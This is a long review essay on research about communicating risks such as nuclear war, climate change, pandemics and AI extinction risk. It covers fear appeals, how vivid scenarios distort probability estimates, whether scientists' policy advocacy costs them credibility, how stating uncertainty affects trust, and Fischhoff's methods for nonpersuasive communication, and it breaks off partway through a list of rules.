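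A reader first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely she is to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant to her, she does nothing further. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. Someone who believes that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, and that she can remember to wear it, will probably start wearing it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who believes it is already too late will try to get rid of the fear instead. She may refuse to think about skin cancer, deny that she is at risk or decide that the message is manipulative, all of which Witte calls fear control. In this model, people react more strongly when the threat seems greater, and their judgment of efficacy determines whether they act or avoid the subject.

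The model also predicts that a scarier message leads to more action as long as readers feel able to cope. At what Witte calls the critical point, the threat begins to outweigh their sense of efficacy, and they switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear. If they believe that nothing would help, they reach this point immediately. The weakness of the idea is that threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it is hard to say beforehand where the critical point is, yet one can always say afterward that a failed message passed it.

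Witte puts nuclear fallout and reactor accidents among the dangers that people dread and feel they can do little about. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. By contrast, few people felt threatened by radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. American officials said in 1988 that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded, because people assumed their own homes were safe.

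### Whether frightening people backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. With an effect of that size, the average person who receives the frightening message is more in line with its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

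Fear appeals had a positive average effect even without an efficacy statement, meaning an assurance that the recommended action works or that the reader can do it. The effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one, although critics had predicted that messages without one would backfire. Very frightening messages, which critics also expected to backfire, did about as well as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.29 either way). The best estimate is that fear beyond a moderate level adds nothing, though a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

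Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This conclusion is about averages over groups of studies, and the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Messages came closest to backfiring when they mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. Their average effect was −0.11, but the true effect could easily be zero.

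The finding on efficacy statements is also weaker evidence against Witte's model than it looks. A tetanus leaflet with no efficacy statement can still work, because readers already know that vaccines exist and where to get one. Witte wrote that people rely on past experience when a message leaves efficacy out. To test her prediction properly, researchers would have to frighten people who believe that nothing can be done. One comparison in the meta-analysis, with 555 people, comes closer to this. The threat had a large effect in the high-efficacy version (0.81) and practically none in the low-efficacy version (−0.01), so it did not backfire even there.

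Fear's effect on what people do is less certain than its effect on what they say. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and its fear appeal made no difference. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers still think that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, recommended against relying on fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she says that teaching people the skills they need to change will usually work better.

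### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after Carl Sagan announced the nuclear winter theory in *Parade*, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about how a nuclear attack affects people in Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They also examined people's behaviour, including how many contacted the White House, Congress, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about weapons or nuclear war or start a new antinuclear movement. Its one surprising effect was to help President Reagan, apparently because people rallied round the flag.

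Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much more change. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to. They also had less faith that their political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

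The two studies mostly measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A person can feel much worse about nuclear war without changing her mind about missiles, particularly if she already thought that missiles prevented it. The second study fits poorly with Witte's model, which predicts that people who feel less able to prevent a danger will turn away from it. But intending to join a campaign is much easier than joining one, and Crossen and colleagues saw no surge of activity.

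Neither study can show exactly what effect the film had. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred among people who hadn't watched it, probably because the controversy reached them anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dread rose by 10 points among viewers and 8 among non-viewers. The 2-point difference could understate the film's effect, because publicity about the film may have caused most of the rise among non-viewers. Attributing all 10 points to the film would also be wrong, because other things happened in those weeks, such as the Soviet walkout from talks on nuclear missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast. Expectations of nuclear war had also peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared, according to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis.

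### Gloom and hope about the climate

Climate researchers have since run a much larger experiment with random assignment. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, using 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant went through one of the 11 or, in the control group, read a passage from a literary text. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message meant to arouse negative emotions about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured four outcomes:

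| Outcome | Most effective approach | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place: +2.3% | No average loss |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future: +2.6% | No average loss, but less support among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share climate information online | The gloomy message: +12.1% | The largest rise of all |
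| Trees planted by doing a tedious task | None | Fewer trees |

In the last task, participants searched through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished. About half of the participants finished all eight pages.

Gloomy messages were clearly shared the most, but they also reduced tree planting. Gloom may have discouraged people from acting, or participants may have run out of time or patience, because the tree planting came last and the approaches that reduced it also took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, and five other approaches now appeared to increase planting. The experiment therefore shows that gloom gets people to share things, but it does not establish that gloom discourages them from acting.

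The effects on belief and policy were small partly because there was little room for improvement. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100. The researchers also report that in a linked study of American participants, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict which approaches would change tree planting. Advocates who are sure that fear or hope makes people act should probably be less confident.

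Scientists who play down the worst cases to keep people hopeful, which RealClimate calls the "reverse double ethical bind", assume that hope works better than fear. Experiments give mixed results. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), gave people articles about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Readers of the dire version became more sceptical of global warming, particularly if they strongly believed that the world is just. But Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), found that good news about carbon emissions made people feel less at risk and less distressed. It motivated people less than bad news did, and it didn't make them feel more capable of helping.

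Under Witte's model, both results could be right, because each experiment offered a different kind of hope. Readers who learn of a solution should feel more able to deal with the threat, while readers who learn that emissions have stopped rising should mainly feel that the threat is smaller. If emissions really have stopped rising, an honest author has to say so, whatever the effect on readers' motivation.

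### Headlines and readings about AI

People who work on present-day harms from AI, such as biased decisions, have often complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which remained much greater throughout.

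This is good evidence about what individual readers feel, but it doesn't entirely settle the complaint, because institutions can still run short of attention. A legislative committee that spends a morning on a hearing about extinction can't use that morning for a hearing on biased hiring software, even if citizens can worry about both.

Specialists' views seem harder to change than the public's, though the evidence is limited. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three were warnings, including a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a calmer summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated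 nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, and one participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. An experiment of that size would probably miss an effect twice as large as the average in the fear appeal meta-analysis, so it can't show that warnings have no effect on experts. The results do make it unlikely that one vivid passage greatly changes their views.

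### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger shift but has a weaker design. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

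The median exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted "40–60%" as 50% and "60–80%" as 70%, so the median rose by 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered their estimates. Those who had heard a great deal changed theirs by 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs, but the group is too small to draw much from.

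There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a sceptic or an hour spent on something unrelated. They had just listened to a speaker with a strong view and may have wanted to please him, although the survey was anonymous. They had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question about probability, which did not assume that companies would go unimpeded.

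Participants also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that the participants had updated their beliefs and not just become confused. This is probably right, but any successful persuasion makes people more confident, whether or not the argument is sound.

### Stories about the reader's own life

An author can also make a danger vivid by putting the reader into it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories in which a future event has disrupted their own lives. The system asks about a person's circumstances, drafts an opening, and suggests phrases as the person continues. The researchers tested it with stories about cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people), but not AI risk. They randomly assigned each participant to write a personal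 story with the system, read an expert's story on the same subject, or use the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

The table gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| How close the danger felt, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
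| How close the danger felt, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The writing reliably made the danger feel close, but it changed political opinions much more on satellites than on science funding. The researchers suggest that people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The effects were generally larger among people less familiar with the subject, as they were at Harvard. This should trouble a writer who wants to inform newcomers, because the readers who are easiest to sway are also the least able to notice what a story leaves out.

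Detail helped some participants and put others off. The story in the science experiment included a 14-month wait to see a specialist, which was the second most common answer both when people said what had worked and when they said what had not. It made the danger real for some, while others didn't believe it. One participant in the satellite experiment called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. One wrote that she had focused more on science funding in her own life than on science funding overall.

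Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to make an invented danger feel as close as a real one. Participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the effects last.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Feeling that a danger is close is different from believing that it is likely, but people find it hard to separate the two. Shortly before the 1976 presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought that candidate was more likely to win. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that this effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. Students asked to picture having an invented disease thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were vague,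 such as an inflamed liver.

How easily people can picture a danger could distort their judgement of global risks in both directions. Most people can picture a nuclear explosion from films, so they may overrate that risk compared with a danger that has no familiar image. People who try to picture how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and can't, may conclude that it won't happen, even though the limits of their imagination are very weak evidence about what AI could do.

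Stories can also distort readers' estimates of probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the break and the invasion together. In answer to a similar question, students gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

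The usual explanation is that the invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the story more convincing even though each added detail is another thing that has to happen. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. If people in the first group had never thought of Poland, their estimate may have been too low, and a story that reminded them of it would have helped. A scenario can therefore show readers a real route to a danger that they had overlooked, while also making that route seem too probable.

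Long scenarios make the error larger. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one believable, but the chance that all ten happen is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). With twenty such steps, it would be about 12%. This supports Huang's complaint about the smooth plot of *AI 2027*, although none of these experiments used that text.

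Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the low probability of a story as the probability of its ending. Suppose the ten-step story has a 35% chance of happening and ends in catastrophe. If there is a 20% chance of reaching the same catastrophe another way when the story doesn't happen, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.20, or 48%. Nearly all detailed scenarios are improbable, so an argument that the ending is improbable also has to address the other routes to it.

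### From health messages to rare, collective dangers

Only 13 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis concerned the environment or society. Their average effect, 0.24, was close to that of the health messages, but the margin of error around it extended almost to zero. The meta-analysis also includes a small experiment from 1965 that compared threats to the listener, his family and the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect (0.84) and the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). With fewer than 30 men in each comparison, this difference could easily be chance. Unfortunately, few people have repeated the experiment with an adequate sample.

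The largest obstacle is probably efficacy. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that a vaccine will protect her, and she can get it in an afternoon, but no reader can prevent a nuclear war alone. If a letter to a legislator lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, with 8 billion people alive, but it would seem to its writer to have no effect. Messages about collective dangers may work better if they describe what a group can achieve. In the climate experiment, stressing that collective action works raised support for policies among people with at least a moderate belief in climate change. But for some dangers nobody knows what would work, and an author who promises a solution to keep readers from despair is misleading them.

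Witte's categories also fit political dangers badly. She lists angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a form of fear control, alongside denial and avoidance. Getting angry at a health warning is a way for a smoker to avoid quitting, but people who live next to a reactor can't make it safer themselves, and protesting may be the most effective thing they can do. Researchers who applied her scheme to global risks would have to decide which political actions count as facing the danger, and those who disagree about the policy would decide differently.

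The studies also differ from existential risk in timescale. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in 194 of the 244 samples for which the meta-analysis reports the delay. This matters little if the goal is a vaccination next week. But reducing a risk that lasts for a century requires people to stay concerned through decades in which nothing happens, and an experiment that ends after twenty minutes provides almost no evidence about whether their concern will last.

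Health researchers can also count any movement in the recommended direction as a success, because they already know that smoking kills. Someone who wants to inform people about a global risk needs to check whether readers' estimates move closer to what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of a severe pandemic, and a message frightens a reader into raising her estimate from 20% to 40%, the usual measures would count it as an effective fear appeal, even though her error grew from 15 percentage points to 35.

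## Whether recommending policies costs experts their credibility

Part of the case for restraint is that scientists who recommend policies may lose the public's trust and damage their colleagues' credibility too. The dispute over Carl Sagan's nuclear winter campaign can't settle whether this happens, because the evidence from it is mostly about what other experts thought of him. Researchers have since tested the public's reaction directly, usually by showing people a short text from an invented scientist and asking how much they trust the scientist.

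### Six posts by Dr Wilson

In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University gave 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts by him, assigned at random. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes what the posts contained:

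1. a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million
2. information about the risks and impacts of climate change
3. the pros and cons of two policies
4. a call for action on climate change, without saying what action
5. a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants
6. a call to build more nuclear power plants

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the loss was slight. Most of the posts also had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists generally.

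The last two posts were about equally specific, so specificity can't be what hurt his credibility. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants in a 2014 poll, and Kotcher and colleagues suggested that readers suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote them. The experiment included only one unpopular policy, so this explanation is a guess. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) followed up on the study in *Controversy matters* by comparing controversial and uncontroversial proposals on flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. Later researchers cite both studies as evidence that scientists lose credibility only when they back a very specific or highly controversial policy.

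The experiment can rule out a large decline in Wilson's credibility but not a small one. About 206 people read each post, and a comparison between two groups of that size would fail to detect a loss of 0.15 standard deviations about two times in three.

The subject, climate change, also matters. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by one of the researchers, conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. He may have had little credibility left to lose with them. A scientist whose field is not yet associated with a political side, such as one who studies asteroids, might lose more.

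A Dutch experiment even found a small benefit from advocacy. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed 996 people a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version gave only facts. In the other, he urged everyone to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers rated his credibility above 5 out of 7 in both versions, but slightly higher when he advocated, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and caring.

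Readers may have liked the personal story more than the advice, and few people feel strongly about garden tiles. The two versions also differed less than they seem to, because both had a title saying that removing all the tiles from Dutch gardens is good for the climate, so the "neutral" professor was already giving advice. Even on this harmless subject, people who worried little about climate change trusted the advocate slightly less than the neutral author, and those who worried a lot trusted him slightly more. The advocacy did not make readers feel more called to act.

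However, *Preregistration*, a plan for testing 20 ways to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists, cites a 2020 experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland. Participants tended to trust climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they were doing.

### What people say they want from scientists

Most people approve of advocacy when researchers ask about it in general. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 Americans and Germans for a 2021 study. One of the researchers reports in Scientific American that 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Only 59% of the American scientists they surveyed agreed.

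Van Sebille and colleagues summarise a study in which advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and more concerned with society's interests. This is a sensible way to judge someone who openly takes a side. Unlike a campaigner, though, an expert whom both parties must accept as a referee can't do without a reputation for objectivity.

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, put similar questions to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. Roughly half of respondents agreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 23% disagreed, and about a quarter took no side. Conservatives and people on the right were less keen on scientists' involvement in policymaking.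 But in most countries people's politics had no clear link to their trust in scientists, so results from the United States, where conservatives trust scientists less, may not apply elsewhere. Chan (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Science*, reports that American trust in science has declined since early 2025, after the survey ended.

These answers probably overstate how much advocacy people will tolerate. People asked about "specific policies" can imagine policies they like, whereas Wilson's readers had to react to a nuclear power plant. *An anchor in troubled times* describes German surveys in which 56% of respondents wanted political decisions on climate change to follow science in September 2019, and 81% wanted this for the coronavirus in April 2020. Yet agreement that scientists should stay out of politics also rose when the pandemic began.

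### Taking sides in an election

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested what such an endorsement does to people who hear about it. In the summer of 2021 he showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations:

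| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

The gains were far too small to make up for the losses. In a country split evenly between the two candidates' supporters, average belief that *Nature* is well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. In the comparison group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the one from *Nature*, but only 23% of those who had read about the endorsement did. The endorsement had almost no benefit to offset these losses, since it barely changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

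Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure the journal had made one. This suggests they learned something about *Nature* and revised their opinion of it, and weren't just briefly irritated. But Zhang didn't follow up with them later, or test whether the same criticism of Trump without an endorsement would have reduced trust as much.

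Zhang explains the contrast with Wilson using a scale proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner, on which advocacy becomes riskier as it depends more on the scientist's own values. Telling people how to vote is near the top of the scale, well above supporting a policy. But the experiments also differ in that Wilson was one man and *Nature* is an institution.

A third set of experiments suggests that partisanship causes much of the loss of credibility, whoever is speaking. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose political posts came from real tweets. Participants rated strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than politically neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less. For moderate Republicans and Democrats, the losses were 9% and 7%. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main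 results. Ratings also varied with the participants' own party. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning academics about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans.

Academics can't entirely avoid this loss of credibility by sticking to research. In another test, Republicans gave lower ratings to economists who had only shared research on a politically charged subject, when the research conflicted with the Republicans' own views. But when Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, the scientists expected a larger one than the experiments found.

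Zhang's results support the worry that advocacy also reduces trust in the advocate's colleagues, at least when a famous journal endorses a candidate, although trust in scientists in general fell much less than trust in *Nature*. Kotcher's results give this worry little support when a single scientist backs a policy. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, cites Zhang and adds a harm that no survey would detect. He argues that when scientists signed a petition about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence plan, the country lost the chance to get an independent expert assessment that everyone would accept.

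### Admitting uncertainty

Experts also worry that they will lose credibility if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

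Across the four experiments, the verbal hedge reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The range reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 and barely changed trust in the source. People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of a real article trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% as much with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% as without one.

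The verbal hedge may be worse for trust because it leaves readers to guess how large the error could be. But vaguer wording isn't always worse. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, apparently because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty.

Ranges for existential risks are a much harder test. The unemployment figure could be off by about 5% either way, whereas the top of a range from 0.01% to 30% is 3,000 times the bottom. In one of the experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range didn't change how uncertain people thought the number was, so a forecaster can't assume that readers will grasp how wide her range is. The experiments also dealt with present and past facts, not forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than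 people who saw a single number did. But if the evidence supports only a range, a single number gains that extra trust by misleading people.

### Balanced and persuasive messages

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared whole messages, some persuasive and some balanced. In April 2021 they gave unvaccinated British adults one of two texts. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, urged vaccination and called the vaccines safe and effective. The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's choice, gave figures for benefits and side effects, said what was still unknown and corrected common misunderstandings. In a second study, 1,034 people read either a persuasive or a balanced text about building a nuclear power station.

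| Average rating out of 7 | Persuasive | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 (could be chance) |
| Trust in the nuclear information | 4.70 | 4.92 |

People who already doubted the vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, and argued with it less in their heads. Sceptics of the vaccines also felt less angry when they read the balanced text. Only the most enthusiastic 14% of readers in the vaccine study found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. So an author who drops the caveats to win over doubters will probably lose some of their trust.

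An expert who argues for a policy may still win more support for it. Readers of the persuasive nuclear text favoured the power station more than readers of the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. Intentions to get vaccinated were the same in both groups. Every participant read a text, so the persuasive version may have raised support, or the balanced one may have lowered it.

Candour doesn't always earn more trust from doubters. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of vaccine hesitancy, 763 people chose the most trustworthy of several messages about a vaccine. A message that fully described both the benefits and the harms got 28% of the votes, and one that gave only the benefit, in its most flattering form, got 29%.

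Kerr and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results can't show which change mattered. They also treated balance and persuasion as alternatives, though they point out that a text could set out all the evidence and then openly recommend something. Many experts would want to write that kind of text, but neither study tested one.

### From one text to a reputation

None of these experiments asked people to judge an expert on human extinction, so applying them to existential risk takes some guesswork. A virologist who calls for laboratory licences would probably lose little credibility, as Wilson did when he called for limits on power plants. If she demands something that many of her readers already dislike, she may lose more, as Wilson did with his nuclear post. If she tells readers which party to vote for, she will probably lose credibility with the other party's supporters.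 Giving her estimate as a range is unlikely to hurt her reputation much, although the COVID-19 result makes this less certain for forecasts.

A reputation also takes years to build, while these participants rated a stranger, or a journal, minutes after reading a short text. Suppose that each public campaign by scientists lowers trust in their field by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. If the losses are permanent, 20 campaigns will lower trust by 0.4, about as much as the *Nature* endorsement would in an evenly divided country. If half of any loss wears off before the next campaign, the total will never exceed 0.04. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over several years to find out which is closer to the truth.

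## Methods for informing without frightening or recommending

Doubters trusted balanced texts more than persuasive ones in the experiments on vaccines and nuclear power, but that finding doesn't settle what a balanced text should include. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has worked on this problem since the 1970s, when companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology asked him and his colleagues for help. In *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), an interview with Fiona Fleck, he recalls the companies saying that they had a wonderful technology, that the public thought it was too risky, and that the psychologists should do something about it. He found that experts could explain nearly everything the public needed to know if they listened to people first and then tested their drafts.

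### Nonpersuasive communication

*Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) distinguishes persuasive from nonpersuasive communication. Fischhoff explains the difference in a chapter of a guide from the FDA, the American drug regulator. Persuasive communication encourages a particular behaviour, such as leaving a dangerous place. Nonpersuasive communication helps people make their own decisions when sensible people could choose differently, such as whether to have an operation with both risks and benefits.

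An author using his method starts with the decision the reader faces. Carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck, lowers the risk of a stroke but can itself cause a stroke or death. Merz and colleagues calculated what share of patients should refuse the operation if they learned about each of its risks:

| Risk | Patients who should refuse |
|---|---|
| Death | 15% |
| Stroke | 5% |
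| Facial paralysis | 3% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| Broken teeth | 0.01% |

A leaflet that clearly explains the top three risks would serve most patients better than one that lists every risk, because readers of the long list may never find the facts that matter. Surgeons should still disclose the other risks, but they can put them further down. Ranking the risks this way assumes that patients choose rationally and know nothing beforehand. Any cut-off is also a judgement about whose needs count, since a few patients would refuse surgery only because of a risk below it, such as a heart attack.

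The same test works for a global danger. If a health minister would act on any pandemic risk above 1%, she needs to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%, but whether the pandemic would kill 10% or 12% of humanity would hardly affect her decision. Governments often have to invent their options, though, as when they regulate a new technology. Besides the numbers, they then need to understand how the danger arises and where someone could interrupt it.

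Next, the author finds out what readers already believe. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Kara Morgan and Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a method. Specialists diagram the factors that affect the outcome, with arrows showing which influence which. Interviewers then ask members of the audience open questions about the subject and compare their answers with the diagram. In a study of radon, people thought the gas contaminated a house permanently, like toxic waste, when it is easy to deal with. A leaflet that only told them how dangerous radon was would have left them believing nothing could be done.

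The interviews can also correct specialists' misunderstandings. Experts in Kenya couldn't understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses until interviews showed that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals. In an American study, first-time mothers wanted to know how safe vaccines were, and sceptics' messages addressed their concerns better than health officials' did.

The draft should then fill the gaps and correct the mistakes, giving probabilities as numbers and defining events precisely. Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives an example from American intelligence. In 1951 analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20% to 80%.

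The last step is to test the draft, most simply by asking several different people to read it and say whatever comes into their minds. Fischhoff told Fleck that this costs essentially nothing and always produces surprises, and he called skipping it "a kind of public health malpractice". Asking readers whether they feel more worried is a poor test because, as the FDA guide warns, people tend to give the answer they think the researcher wants. It is better to ask what they now think the probability is, or what licensing would do. A nonpersuasive text has worked if readers choose as they would have with full information, even if their choices differ.

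The method is harder to use when the reader has no decision to make. Casman and colleagues modelled what happens when a parasite that is slow to detect gets into a city's drinking water. They found that warnings to boil the water would reach people with weak immune systems too late to help. The FDA guide suggests that officials might do better to spend the money on bottled water for these people. Private readers would be in much the same position in a sudden nuclear attack. An author who works through Fischhoff's steps may find that a government ministry could make better use of the information than private readers could.

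### Five rules for evidence

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, set out a shorter guide. One of the authors was the statistician David Spiegelhalter, and the article appeared in *Nature* during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Effectiviology, in *Evidence Communication*, puts the rules in practical terms:

1. Inform people, don't persuade them.
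2. Give all the significant views, but avoid false balance by making clear how well the evidence supports each.
3. Disclose uncertainties.
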